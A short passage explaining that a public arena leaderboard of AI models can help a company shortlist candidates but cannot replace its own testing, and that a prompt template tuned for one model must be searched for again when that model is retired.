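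An arena's leaderboard can still help the company decide which models to try. It can't replace the test, because the voters wrote other prompts for other purposes and liked the answers for reasons that may not matter to a sorting program. If the developer later retires the model, the company will have to search for a template again, since the old one was the best only for the old model.
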